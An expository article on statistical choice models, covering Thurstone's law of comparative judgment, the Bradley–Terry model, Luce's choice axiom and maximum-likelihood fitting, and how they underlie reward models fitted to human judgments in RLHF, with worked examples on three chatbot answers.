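# Fitting reward models to choices: Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and single-threshold accept models

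## Latent utilities, noise and thresholds

Choice models are statistical models that estimate how much people value things from the choices they make. Psychologists built the first ones in the 1920s to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. Economists adopted them in the 1970s for uses such as predicting how many people would ride a planned railway. AI developers now use the same models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's opinions of a chatbot's answers into a numerical score and then trains the chatbot to raise that score.

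In all of these uses, a choice gives little information. Picking one answer over another shows which seemed better but not by how much, and clicking a thumbs-up shows that an answer was good enough but not how good it was. Choice models address this by assuming that each choice depends on an underlying continuous quantity. The *latent utility* of an option, written u, is the unobserved number that measures how good the option is to the person choosing.

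Suppose a chatbot gives three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and their utilities to one reader are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8. The units are arbitrary, but the relative spacing is meaningful, with A somewhat better than B and C well behind both. If the reader always chose the answer with the higher utility, her choices would reveal only that she ranks A above B and B above C. Utilities of 100, 0.4 and 0.3 would produce the same choices. The spacing can be estimated because people are inconsistent in a patterned way. They often reverse their choices when two options are close in utility and seldom do so when the options are far apart.

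### Why the same person answers differently

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), observed that a person who judges the same pair of specimens repeatedly does not always give the same verdict. He concluded that the inner reaction to each specimen fluctuates around a most common value. He declined to say whether that reaction was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, since his mathematics depended only on its distribution. In present terms, the reaction on any one occasion is u plus *noise*, the part of a judgment that varies from one occasion or person to the next. The standard deviation of the noise, written s, measures how widely the judgments scatter.

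People who judge AI answers are also inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should draw on what they remember about a user, had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They favoured it again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small, with only 29 comparisons in the "slightly better" group. Participants could also answer "about the same", so those who didn't favour the same answer again did not necessarily prefer the other one. Still, the difference between the groups is in the direction a noise model predicts.

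It is less settled why people waver. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* lists fluctuating attention, rules of thumb and noise in neurons as possible sources. Some wavering may be a real change in what a person wants. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reports that people choosing between snacks changed how much they liked particular snacks within a single session, and that these changing values predicted their choices better than the values they had stated. Other answers are slips. *Noise in Cognition* distinguishes slips from noise in a person's estimates, because noisy estimates make answers more variable when two options are close, while slips don't depend on how close the options are.

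People may also vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had participants choose between lotteries and paid them for one decision drawn at random. They asked some questions three times at long intervals, without warning, and others three times in a row, after announcing the repetition. If tastes drift with mood, or if people err in weighing the options, answers should vary across the long intervals but not across immediate repeats. But 71% of participants varied their answers across immediate repeats, compared with 90% at long intervals, and 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a coin decide. Of those who varied their immediate answers, 79% said they did so deliberately, typically as a hedge.

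Agranov and Ortoleva take this as evidence of deliberate randomization, but acknowledge that this depends on their assumption that tastes don't change between a question and its immediate repeat. A person judging chatbot answers has less reason to hedge, because they aren't choosing between gambles and are unlikely to see the same pair three times in a row. The result does show that a person's choices can vary without being errors.

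Annotators may also sometimes answer without having any underlying utility. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that such scores record no preference, since a greeting offers so little to have a preference about. They accept training a model on the choices of someone who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts, which they regard as a weak preference, but they object to treating every inconsistency as a sign of a weak preference. The greeting is an extreme case from a set of 44 that they selected for large differences in score, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

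The noise term in a choice model covers all of this variation, whatever its cause. This is adequate as long as the judgments scatter around a stable centre, but not if some influence always pushes them the same way. If a rater leans towards whichever answer comes first, and A always comes first, collecting more judgments will not correct the bias. In the data developers use for training, noise also includes disagreement between people, because the same answer rarely goes back to the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Thurstone thought it safe in practice to treat a group as if it were one wavering observer, provided the group was not "split in some curious way".

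### Comparisons and accept judgments

A *threshold*, written τ, is the level that a noisy quantity must pass for a person to give a particular response. A *comparison*, a judgment of which of two options is better, involves a threshold at zero. The person has a noisy reaction to option i and another to option j, and picks i if her reaction to i is the higher. Subtracting one reaction from the other gives the rule

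choose i over j when (u_i − u_j) + ε > 0,

where ε is the noise in the difference. An *accept judgment* is a yes or no about one option taken alone, and its rule is

accept i when u_i + ε > τ.

Here τ is the person's standard, which is high for someone demanding and low for someone easily pleased. Koyejo writes both rules in this form in the Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, with τ fixed at zero for the single option.

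When the reader compares A with B, A's utility exceeds B's by 0.8. If the noise is −0.5, the sum is 0.3 and she picks A. If it is −0.9, the sum is −0.1 and she picks B. If it is +3, the sum is 3.8 and she picks A again, but the record is the same as when the sum was 0.3. Accept judgments lose information in the same way. If her threshold is 0.5, she rejects B, whose utility is 0.4, when the noise is zero, and accepts it whether the noise is 0.2 or 5. Both kinds of judgment reduce a continuous quantity to one bit, which records only the side of the threshold it fell on.

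Over many occasions these bits add up to a frequency, and the frequency does carry information about distance. A beats B whenever the noise exceeds −0.8, and how often that happens depends on how the noise is distributed. The *link function* is the curve that turns a utility difference into a choice probability. Normally distributed noise gives the cumulative normal curve, which is the link in Thurstone's model. Logistic noise, which has a similar bell shape with somewhat heavier tails, gives the *logistic function*

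σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which is the link in the Bradley–Terry model. It climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape and passes through one half at x = 0, where the two options are equally good or where a single option sits exactly on the threshold. For the three answers it gives these probabilities:

| Judgment | Distance above the threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 69.0% |
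| B beats C | 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2 | 76.9% |
| A beats C | 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0 | 88.1% |
| Reader accepts A | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 66.8% |
| Reader accepts B | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Reader accepts C | −0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3 | 21.4% |

B does well in one half of the table and poorly in the other. It beats C three times in four, yet the reader turns it down more often than not, because C is a weak rival and 0.5 is a fairly strict standard. (Using σ for both halves assumes that the two kinds of judgment are equally noisy. That is a convenience, since a comparison involves two noisy reactions and an accept judgment only one.)

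Logistic noise on this scale has s = π/√3, or about 1.81, which is more than twice the gap between A and B, so the worse answer wins 31% of the time. Halving s would raise A's share of wins to 83.2% for the same gap. The curve flattens towards its ends. Widening a gap from 0 to 0.8 adds 19 percentage points to the better answer's chances, while widening it from 2.0 to 2.8 adds only 6, so choice frequencies are much more informative about small differences in utility than about large ones.

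The same curve predicts how often a person will give the same verdict twice. If she judges a pair twice, independently, and prefers the better answer with probability p each time, her verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 57% for A against B and 79% for A against C. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports similar retest rates, 58.6% for slight preferences and 73.9% for strong ones. The match is weak evidence for the formula, which allows any rate from 50% to 100%.

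The evidence is mixed on whether choice probabilities depend only on the gap in utility. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, people chose more consistently the further apart they had rated two items, and less consistently the more their ratings of those items had varied. The combined value of the two items made no difference. This is what the models require, since in them the gap and the noise affect choices but the overall level of utility does not. Agranov and Ortoleva's results fit the models less well. Their participants varied their answers almost only on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, but these were not always the questions where the lotteries had the closest expected utilities. The results may differ partly because a person's own ratings may be closer to her latent utilities than a formula for the worth of a lottery is.

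### From choices back to utilities

The table gives probabilities for known utilities, but an analyst starts with the choices and must estimate the utilities. The *likelihood* of a set of utilities is the probability that the model, given those utilities, assigns to the choices people made. The method of maximum likelihood selects the utilities that maximize it. Suppose A beats B in seven comparisons out of ten. If the utility gap is d and the comparisons are independent, the likelihood is σ(d)⁷ × (1 − σ(d))³. A gap of 0 gives 0.00098 and a gap of 2 gives 0.00070. The likelihood peaks at 0.00222 when the gap is about 0.85, where σ(d) = 0.7. The true gap of 0.8 does almost as well, so ten comparisons are far too few to distinguish the two. With many options, the analyst multiplies one such factor for each recorded choice or, more conveniently, adds the factors' logarithms, whose sum peaks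 at the same utilities. Each accept judgment also contributes a factor, σ(u − τ) for a yes and 1 − σ(u − τ) for a no.

A *reward model* is a network that gives each response to a prompt a score that predicts people's judgments. "Reward" is the term in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, and Koyejo treats it as equivalent to the "utility" of choice models. RLHF has three steps. First, developers collect judgments from *raters*, the people whose comparisons or accept judgments serve as training data. Second, they fit the reward model to those judgments, usually by maximum likelihood. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this step as fitting a latent utility model. The main difference from the example of A, B and C is that a network computes each utility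 from the text, so it can score answers that nobody has judged. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, because the reward model predicts the raters' judgments imperfectly and training hard against it tends to exploit its mistakes.

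Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as one part of a longer training sequence that now includes imitating good answers and practicing on problems with checkable solutions. He reports that developers commonly train on relative judgments between answers. But for models already in public use, one of the most common ways to gather feedback is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, which yields accept judgments.

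## Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

The Thurstone model uses normal noise and the Bradley–Terry model uses logistic noise, but the two are so similar that the difference seldom matters in practice. The models' shared assumption that every option is equally hard to judge matters more. Thurstone's original law did not make this assumption.

### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone called a person's inner reaction to a specimen the *discriminal process*, and the standard deviation of those reactions, here written s, the *discriminal dispersion*. Each specimen has its own dispersion because some specimens are harder to judge than others. *Psychophysical Analysis* gives the example of a beautiful but unusual handwriting, or one in German script, which may stir prejudices that have little to do with the penmanship.

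If a person's reactions to two specimens are both normally distributed, so is the difference between them. Its mean is u_i − u_j, and its standard deviation is √(s_i² + s_j² − 2 r s_i s_j), where r is the correlation between the two reactions in the same judgment. Specimen i wins whenever the difference is above zero, so its share of wins depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero. Call that number z_ij. A table of the normal curve gives it for any observed share: 0 for 50%, 0.50 for 69%, 0.99 for 84%. Multiplying it by the standard deviation gives the utility gap,

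u_i − u_j = z_ij √(s_i² + s_j² − 2 r s_i s_j),

which is the law of comparative judgment.

The analyst observes z_ij but also needs the square root to calculate the gap on the left-hand side. Suppose i wins 71% of the time, so that z_ij is 0.55, and r is zero. The gap is then 0.78 if both dispersions are 1, and 2.35 if both are 3.

### Five cases

Each pair of specimens gives one win rate and so one equation, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 equations from n specimens. Thurstone assumed a single r for the whole series, because if r could differ from pair to pair, every equation would add an unknown and no amount of data would be enough. The unknowns are then n utilities, n dispersions and r. Setting one specimen's utility to zero and its dispersion to one removes two of them, leaving 2n − 1. Four specimens give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten for nine, so solving the full law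 takes at least five specimens.

He then listed five cases, each simpler to work with than the one before or wider in its use:

| Case | What it adds | Unknowns | Fewest specimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times; r is constant | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| II | Many people judge each pair once | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| III | r is zero | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| IV | Dispersions differ only moderately | 2n − 2 | 4 |
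| V | All dispersions are equal | n − 1 | 2 |

Thurstone defended r = 0 by pointing to two influences with opposite effects on r. A judge in a generous mood reacts more favourably to both specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for something as complex as handwriting. He concluded that r was probably near zero for handwriting, but offered this as a conjecture for experiments to confirm.

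Thurstone introduced Case IV to make hand calculation easier. He wrote that the labour of building a scale with the full equation was "almost prohibitive", so he replaced the square root with 0.707(s_i + s_j), which makes the equation linear. The approximation is good. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, it gives 1.77, while the exact value is 1.80. Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful.

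In Case V, the square root reduces to √2 times the common dispersion. With that dispersion as the unit, the law becomes u_i − u_j = 1.414 z_ij. Thurstone thought this version suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. It is nevertheless the version that remained in use. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) defines the Thurstone model as the one in which a win rate is the cumulative normal curve applied to a difference in worth, with no separate dispersions.

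### Normality as a definition

Thurstone chose the spacing of the psychological scale so that the reactions to a specimen follow a normal curve. He argued that this did not require assuming that inner reactions are normal, because the scale is an artificial construct with no spacing until someone supplies one.

With a single specimen, we can't test whether reactions are normally distributed, because some stretching of the scale will turn any continuous spread of reactions into a normal one. A second specimen makes a test possible. The first has already fixed the scale's spacing, at least where reactions to the two overlap, and reactions to the second may not be normal on that scale. Thurstone accepted this. He proposed checking whether scale positions stay the same when different specimens define them, and argued that only one form of distribution could pass. He reported that a rectangular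 distribution gives gross discrepancies between predicted and observed win rates. He suggested trying triangular and other forms, and thought a proper demonstration would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement.

Thurstone was more guarded in *Psychophysical Analysis*, where he treated normality as a hypothesis "subject to verification in every case". Most of his experiments supported it reasonably well, but certain stimuli did not fit. He also conceded that the definition does not cover Case II, because how a crowd's opinions of a piece of handwriting are distributed is a question of fact. So the definition fixes the units, but whether the same units work for several specimens or several judges is an empirical question.

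In Case V, the z values are proportional to the utility gaps. The gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, so the z values must add up in the same way. Any three specimens are therefore enough to test the model, because two of their win rates predict the third.

### Equal frequencies, unequal gaps

Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that differences people notice equally often can be treated as equal only when the specimens are equally ambiguous. Builders of educational scales had treated them as equal without this condition.

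He imagined three pieces of handwriting, A, B and C, each better than the last and each harder to judge. Suppose their dispersions are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. If B lies one of A's dispersions above A, and C lies one of B's dispersions above B, the gaps are 1 and 1.5. The law gives a 71% win rate for both pairs, since z = 1/√(1 + 2.25) = 0.55 for B over A and z = 1.5/√(2.25 + 5.06) = 0.55 for C over B. An analyst who assumed equal dispersions would therefore place the three specimens at equal intervals, although the gap between B and C is 50% larger than the gap between A and B.

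A badly distorted scale can fit pairwise data almost perfectly, so she would learn little about the distortion from the additivity check. From two win rates of 71% she would predict that C beats A 86.6% of the time, and the true figure is 84.5%. She would need about 2,600 judgments of each pair before the discrepancy reached twice its standard error.

Thurstone's converse example is easier to detect. B and C have the same utility, above A's, but judges agree closely about A and B and disagree widely about C. Judges prefer B to C half the time. B beats A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time, while C beats A only 70 or 80% of the time, because many judges see C as worse than the average view of A. No model in which the win rate depends only on u_i − u_j can reproduce this, because the even split between B and C would give them the same utility, and they would then have to do equally well against A.

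Thurstone thought it safe to assume equal dispersions for lifted weights, where careful experimenters used identical cylinders and even kept them at the same temperature. He thought the assumption unlikely to hold for English compositions, which are more like a chatbot's answers than lifted weights are.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a positive number π, its strength, and makes the probability that i beats j

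p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

An option with twice its rival's strength wins two times in three. Dividing p_ij by p_ji gives the *odds* that i wins, which are simply π_i/π_j. Taking logarithms, with u = log π, gives

log(p_ij / p_ji) = u_i − u_j.

The left side is the *logit* of the win rate. Solving for p_ij gives σ(u_i − u_j), the form used earlier. For the three chatbot answers with utilities 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8, the strengths are 3.32, 1.49 and 0.45. The odds are 2.23 to 1 for A against B, 3.32 to 1 for B against C, and 7.39 to 1 for A against C.

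Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, unaware that Ernst Zermelo had worked it out in the late 1920s to rate chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history and collects more than twenty ways to arrive at the formula. The project began after a stranger at a conference asked Hamilton why she should prefer the Bradley–Terry model to Thurstone's. He answered that it was simpler and analytically nicer, which didn't convince her. Three of the routes bear most directly on what the model assumes about people.

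#### Odds that multiply

In the example, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C (2.23 × 3.32 = 7.39). The statistician I. J. Good took this property as his starting point in 1955. If u_i is the logarithm of the odds that i beats a fixed reference option, chosen arbitrarily, then the multiplication rule gives log(p_ij/p_ji) + u_j = u_i, which is the model's logit form.

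Equivalently, a cycle must be equally likely in either direction, so the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equals the chance of the three opposite results. For the three answers, 0.690 × 0.769 × 0.119 and 0.310 × 0.231 × 0.881 are both about 6.3%.

It is less clear why odds should multiply. Hamilton and colleagues present the intuition that if j does better against k than against l, i should too. But every model with an increasing link function satisfies that, including Case V, in which z values add instead of log odds. Multiplying odds is only the simplest such rule. The mathematician Thomas Jech gave another argument in 1983. If i and k never meet but both play j, Jech judges i better when i beats j and j beats k, judges k better when both results are reversed, and otherwise makes no judgment. The probability of judging i better, divided by the probability of judging k better,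 is then the odds of i beating j times the odds of j beating k. Jech called this the only correct way of comparing records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". His argument depends heavily on ignoring the mixed results.

A better justification, from Bühlmann and Huber in 1963, assumes that, for a fixed schedule of comparisons, each option's total number of wins contains all the information in the data about its strength. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged. The likelihood must then stay the same too, so the two directions of the cycle are equally probable, which implies the multiplication rule. An analyst who ranks options by their win totals when every pair has met equally often, and treats those totals as all the evidence, is therefore committed to Bradley–Terry.

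#### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an assumption about choices among any number of options. Let T be a full set of options, S a smaller set drawn from it, and p_S(i) the probability that a person offered S chooses i. The *choice axiom* is

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ p_T(k), with the sum taken over every k in S.

In other words, removing options from a menu doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of choosing the remaining ones. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the reader, offered all three answers, would choose A 63.1% of the time, B 28.4% and C 8.5%. Without C, A's probability becomes 63.1/(63.1 + 28.4), or 69.0%.

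If each π_i equals p_T(i), or any fixed multiple of it, the axiom becomes p_S(i) = π_i / Σ π_k. When S contains two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Luce motivated the axiom by supposing that a person first narrows the menu to S and then chooses within S. The probability of ending up with i is the probability of narrowing to S times p_S(i), and he argued that for a simple decision this product should not depend on S. He allowed that the intermediate categories probably do affect complex choices, which is a large exception because people sort most menus worth studying into categories.

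#### Noise with an extreme-value distribution

We can also start from Thurstone's model and change the noise. Each option i has a reaction u_i + X_i, where the X_i are independent and follow the *Gumbel distribution*, for which the probability that X is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its bell-shaped curve has a longer tail towards high values. The person chooses the option with the highest reaction.

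A Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time Y, so u_i + X_i = log π_i − log Y_i = −log(Y_i/π_i), and the option with the highest reaction is the one with the shortest time Y_i/π_i. It is as if each option had an alarm clock set to ring at random, at an average rate of π_i. The probability that clock i rings at about time t, before any of the others, is proportional to π_i e^(−π_i t) multiplied by e^(−π_j t) for each rival j. Adding this up over all t gives π_i divided by the sum of all the strengths, which is Bradley–Terry for two options and Luce's rule for more. The link function is the logistic σ because the difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution.

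As Hamilton and colleagues recount, Thompson and Singh proposed a psychological explanation for this kind of noise in 1967. They supposed that a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of these stimuli, it tends towards a normal distribution, and comparisons follow Thurstone's model. If it is their maximum, it tends towards the Gumbel or one of two related distributions, and comparisons follow Bradley–Terry. On this account, people who judge an essay by its general impression should differ in their noise from people who judge it by its most striking feature. The idea is attractive, but the difference is hard to detect in win rates.

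### When the two theories coincide

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how far Luce's axiom, which restricts observable choices, agrees with Thurstone's theory, which describes unobservable reactions. He considered Thurstone-style models in which the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, but need not be normal.

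For comparisons of two options, such a model matches Luce's axiom if and only if the difference between two noise terms is logistic, as Adams and Messick proved in 1957. Gumbel noise meets this condition, as do some other distributions that Yellott describes as technically acceptable but "not at all appealing". Gumbel noise is the only kind that also matches the axiom for choices among three options. Even unlimited pairwise data that fitted Bradley–Terry perfectly would therefore not determine the distribution of the individual reactions, but adding choices among three options would.

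Thurstone's Case V never matches the axiom exactly, because its differences are normally distributed. Yellott also found that no other noise distribution can reproduce all of Case V's predictions for pairs. Within this class of models, a perfect fit to Case V would therefore imply that the noise is normal.

The restriction to independent noise is essential. If all the reactions share a noise component, it cancels when a person compares them and does not affect the choices, even if it is not normal. Yellott showed that a Case V model with any common correlation r makes the same predictions as one with r = 0 and rescaled utilities. Thurstone's worry about whether r is really zero therefore does not matter for Case V, as long as r is the same for all pairs.

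Yellott also looked for a premise that would have led Thurstone to Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then one drink from k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that her probability of choosing coffee should be the same for every k. Among independent-noise models, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The highest of k Gumbel reactions has the same spread as a single one and is shifted upwards by the same amount for each drink, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The highest of k normal reactions becomes less variable as k grows, so she chooses her favourite drink more often.

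The premise is more reasonable than the argument built on it. If the cups really are indistinguishable, a person presumably has one reaction to each drink, not k independent ones. Extra cups then change nothing under any noise distribution, including the normal. The result singles out Gumbel noise only because each identical cup gets its own noise, which also causes trouble for Luce's axiom below.

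### Telling logistic from normal noise

Suppose A beats B in 69% of comparisons, B beats C in 77%, and A beats C in 88%. Each model converts these win rates into gaps, and the first two gaps should add up to the third.

| | A over B | B over C | Sum | A over C, measured directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 69% | 77% | | 88% |
| Logit gap (Bradley–Terry) | 0.80 | 1.21 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| Case V gap (Thurstone) | 0.70 | 1.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |

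The two rows of gaps are in different units, so only the mismatch within each row matters. Computed before rounding, the mismatch is 0.02 for the logit gaps and 0.08 for the Case V gaps. Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88.2% of the time, and Case V predicts 89.2%. Bradley–Terry fits better because the win rates come from the earlier example, where a logistic curve generated them. Detecting Case V's mismatch at twice its standard error would take about 7,000 comparisons of each pair.

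Real data can instead lean slightly toward Case V. Cattelan gives the answers of 303 students in Vienna who compared every pair of six European universities and said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. If undecided answers count as half a vote for each side, London beat Paris 65.7% of the time, Paris beat Stockholm 71.9%, and London beat Stockholm 85.6%. Given the first two figures, Bradley–Terry predicts 83.1% for the third and Case V predicts 83.8%. Case V also comes slightly closer when Milan, Barcelona or St. Gallen replaces Paris as the middle university. But its advantage is at most about 0.7 percentage points, while the sampling error in the gap between prediction and result is about 3 points, even on the generous assumption that each student's answers are independent.

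Results like these are typical. Luce published a table in 1959 showing that the two models' predictions for pairs are virtually identical. Hamilton and colleagues, citing Chambers and Cox (1967) and Stern (1992), report that the fitted models are usually very similar in practice. In 1969 Dawkins proposed a model that, for pairs, amounts to a Thurstone model with exponential noise, which is lopsided rather than bell-shaped. Yellott notes that all three models fit Dawkins's large collection of pairwise data very well. The Dawkins model predicts 80.7% on the London, Paris and Stockholm figures, which is further off but still within two standard errors.

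This is because the two link functions, the logistic and cumulative normal curves, never differ by as much as one percentage point after the best rescaling. In the tails, though, they differ widely in relative terms. For two options four units apart on the z scale, the normal curve gives the weaker one about one win in 32,000, while the matching logistic curve gives it about one in 900. Few studies measure win rates that extreme. If an analyst infers them by adding up many small gaps, her estimates depend on which curve she chose.

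For ordinary pairwise data, convenience is a reasonable basis for choosing Bradley–Terry, though it is not evidence about how people's reactions vary. The model's formula needs no table of the normal curve, its odds are easy to interpret, and win totals summarize the results.

### Near-duplicate options

Luce's axiom is stronger than the Bradley–Terry formula because it covers menus of every size. Gérard Debreu challenged it in 1960 with a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, with the symphony available under either of two conductors. Blavatskyy (2023) describes a better-known version, in which a commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour.

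If the commuter took the car half the time before the red bus was added, he should presumably still take it half the time, with the two buses splitting the other half. The blue bus's probability would then fall from 50% to 25%. The axiom rules this out because it requires the ratio of car to blue bus to stay 1 to 1. Since the red bus must also match the blue one, each option gets a third, and the car loses a third of its users.

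Kohli and Jedidi point out that the example also violates a much weaker condition, which allows other options to change the ratio of two choice probabilities but not their order. If a person chooses A over B 60% of the time and a twin of A is then added, the twins get 30% each and B keeps its 40%. B is now more likely to be chosen than A, although neither option has changed.

In the race between alarm clocks, a second bus adds a second clock with its own independent chance of ringing early, so the two buses together win more often than one would. The axiom goes wrong here because a commuter who feels like taking the blue bus on a given morning feels equally like taking the red one. His reactions to the two buses rise and fall together, so Thurstone's r for them is close to 1. Normal noise would not correct the prediction, because Case V with independent reactions also gives three equal options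 a third each.

Duplicate options cause no problem when people choose between only two options at a time. Car against blue bus, car against red bus and blue bus against red bus all come out at 50%, and a Bradley–Terry model with three equal utilities fits these data perfectly. The error appears when someone uses those utilities to predict a choice among all three. Similarly, utilities fitted to pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers may predict further comparisons well but overstate how often a rater would pick one of several paraphrases from a longer list.

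The problem appears when menus of different sizes are combined. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* extends the rule about cycles to such data by requiring the product of choice frequencies to be the same in both directions round any cycle of overlapping menus. One such cycle compares car with blue bus in the menu of three, then blue bus with red bus and red bus with car in menus of two. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 in one direction and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 in the other. The products differ by a factor of two, so the axiom fails, although the three pairwise menus on their own satisfy it.

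Similar options can cause trouble even in pairs if one of them is slightly better. *Random Utility Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard example of a trip to Rome, a trip to Paris, and the same trip to Paris plus one dollar. A person may be evenly divided between Rome and either Paris trip, yet always choose Paris with the dollar over Paris without it. To keep the odds finite, suppose she does so 99% of the time. Bradley–Terry and Case V then both predict that she will choose Paris with the dollar over Rome 99% of the time. Thurstone's full law can fit her choices if r is nearly 1 for the two Paris trips and lower for either of them against Rome, because the difference between her reactions to the two Paris trips then hardly varies and one dollar is enough to decide it. But that requires a separate r for each pair, which Thurstone had to give up to make his equations soluble.

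## Estimating utilities from comparisons

An analyst fits the Bradley–Terry model by finding the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose raters compare A, B and C in pairs, 100 times per pair. A beats B 69 times, B beats C 77 times and A beats C 88 times. Utilities of 1.2 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.8 for C predict these counts after rounding, so a sound method should recover gaps of about 0.8 between A and B and 1.2 between B and C.

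### Maximum likelihood

Write w_ij for the number of times i beats j. The log-likelihood is

L(u) = Σ w_ij log σ(u_i − u_j),

with the sum taken over every ordered pair of options. If all three utilities are equal, each of the 300 judgments has probability one half, and L is 300 × log 0.5 = −207.9. At the best-fitting utilities it is −152.5.

The analyst climbs from the lower figure to the higher one by following the gradient. Each win by i over j pushes u_i up by 1 − σ(u_i − u_j), the probability the model gave to the opposite result. Each loss to j pushes it down by σ(u_i − u_j). Surprising results therefore push hardest. Adding up the pushes gives

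∂L/∂u_i = W_i − Σ_j N_ij σ(u_i − u_j),

where W_i is i's total number of wins and N_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. The sum on the right is the number of wins the model expects i to have, so the gradient is observed wins minus expected wins. At equal utilities every answer should win 100 times. A has 157 wins, B has 108 and C has 35, so the gradient is +57 for A, +8 for B and −65 for C.

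At the maximum all three differences are zero. The fitted model then reproduces every option's total wins, as Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. It need not reproduce the result for each pair. L is also concave in the utilities, so it has no lower peaks where an uphill search could get stuck.

Zermelo's method works with the strengths π = e^u. Setting observed wins equal to expected wins gives W_i = Σ_j N_ij π_i/(π_i + π_j), and solving for the π_i in the numerator gives the update

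π_i ← W_i / Σ_j [N_ij / (π_i + π_j)].

This amounts to multiplying each strength by the ratio of observed to expected wins. Starting from equal strengths, and updating all three answers at once, the first rounds go as follows:

| Round | Strengths of A, B, C | Expected wins of A, B, C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.57, 1.08, 0.35 | 141.0, 116.3, 42.7 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
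| 2 | 1.75, 1.00, 0.29 | 149.4, 114.2, 36.3 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.84, 0.95, 0.28 | 152.9, 111.5, 35.6 | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Limit | 1.95, 0.88, 0.26 | 157, 108, 35 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Both gaps are within 0.01 of their limits after eight rounds. The estimates closely match the true gaps because the example uses rounded counts instead of sampled ones. In a real sample of this size, chance would typically move each estimated gap by about 0.2.

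Eight rounds is no trouble for three answers, but the method can be very slow on large data sets. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equations into a different update,

π_i ← Σ_j [w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (π_i + π_j)],

and proved that it reaches the same maximum. On A, B and C it comes within 0.01 in three rounds, updating one answer at a time. In simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took about 1,270 rounds on average and Newman's took 12. On real data without ties, which ranged from dominance contests among wolves to guesses about which of two faces was older, the new update needed between 3 and 41 times fewer rounds.

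### Options that never lose

Suppose instead that A wins all 100 of its comparisons with B and all 100 with C, while B still beats C 77 times in 100. If A's lead over B is d, the probability of 100 straight wins over B is σ(d)¹⁰⁰. This is 0.8% for a lead of 3, 51% for a lead of 5 and 99.5% for a lead of 10. It keeps rising as d grows, so no finite estimate of d is best.

L. R. Ford found in 1957 exactly when the likelihood has a finite and unique maximum, and *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) restates his condition. However we split the options into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other at least once. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. For example, the condition holds if C beats B once, B beats A once and A beats C once.

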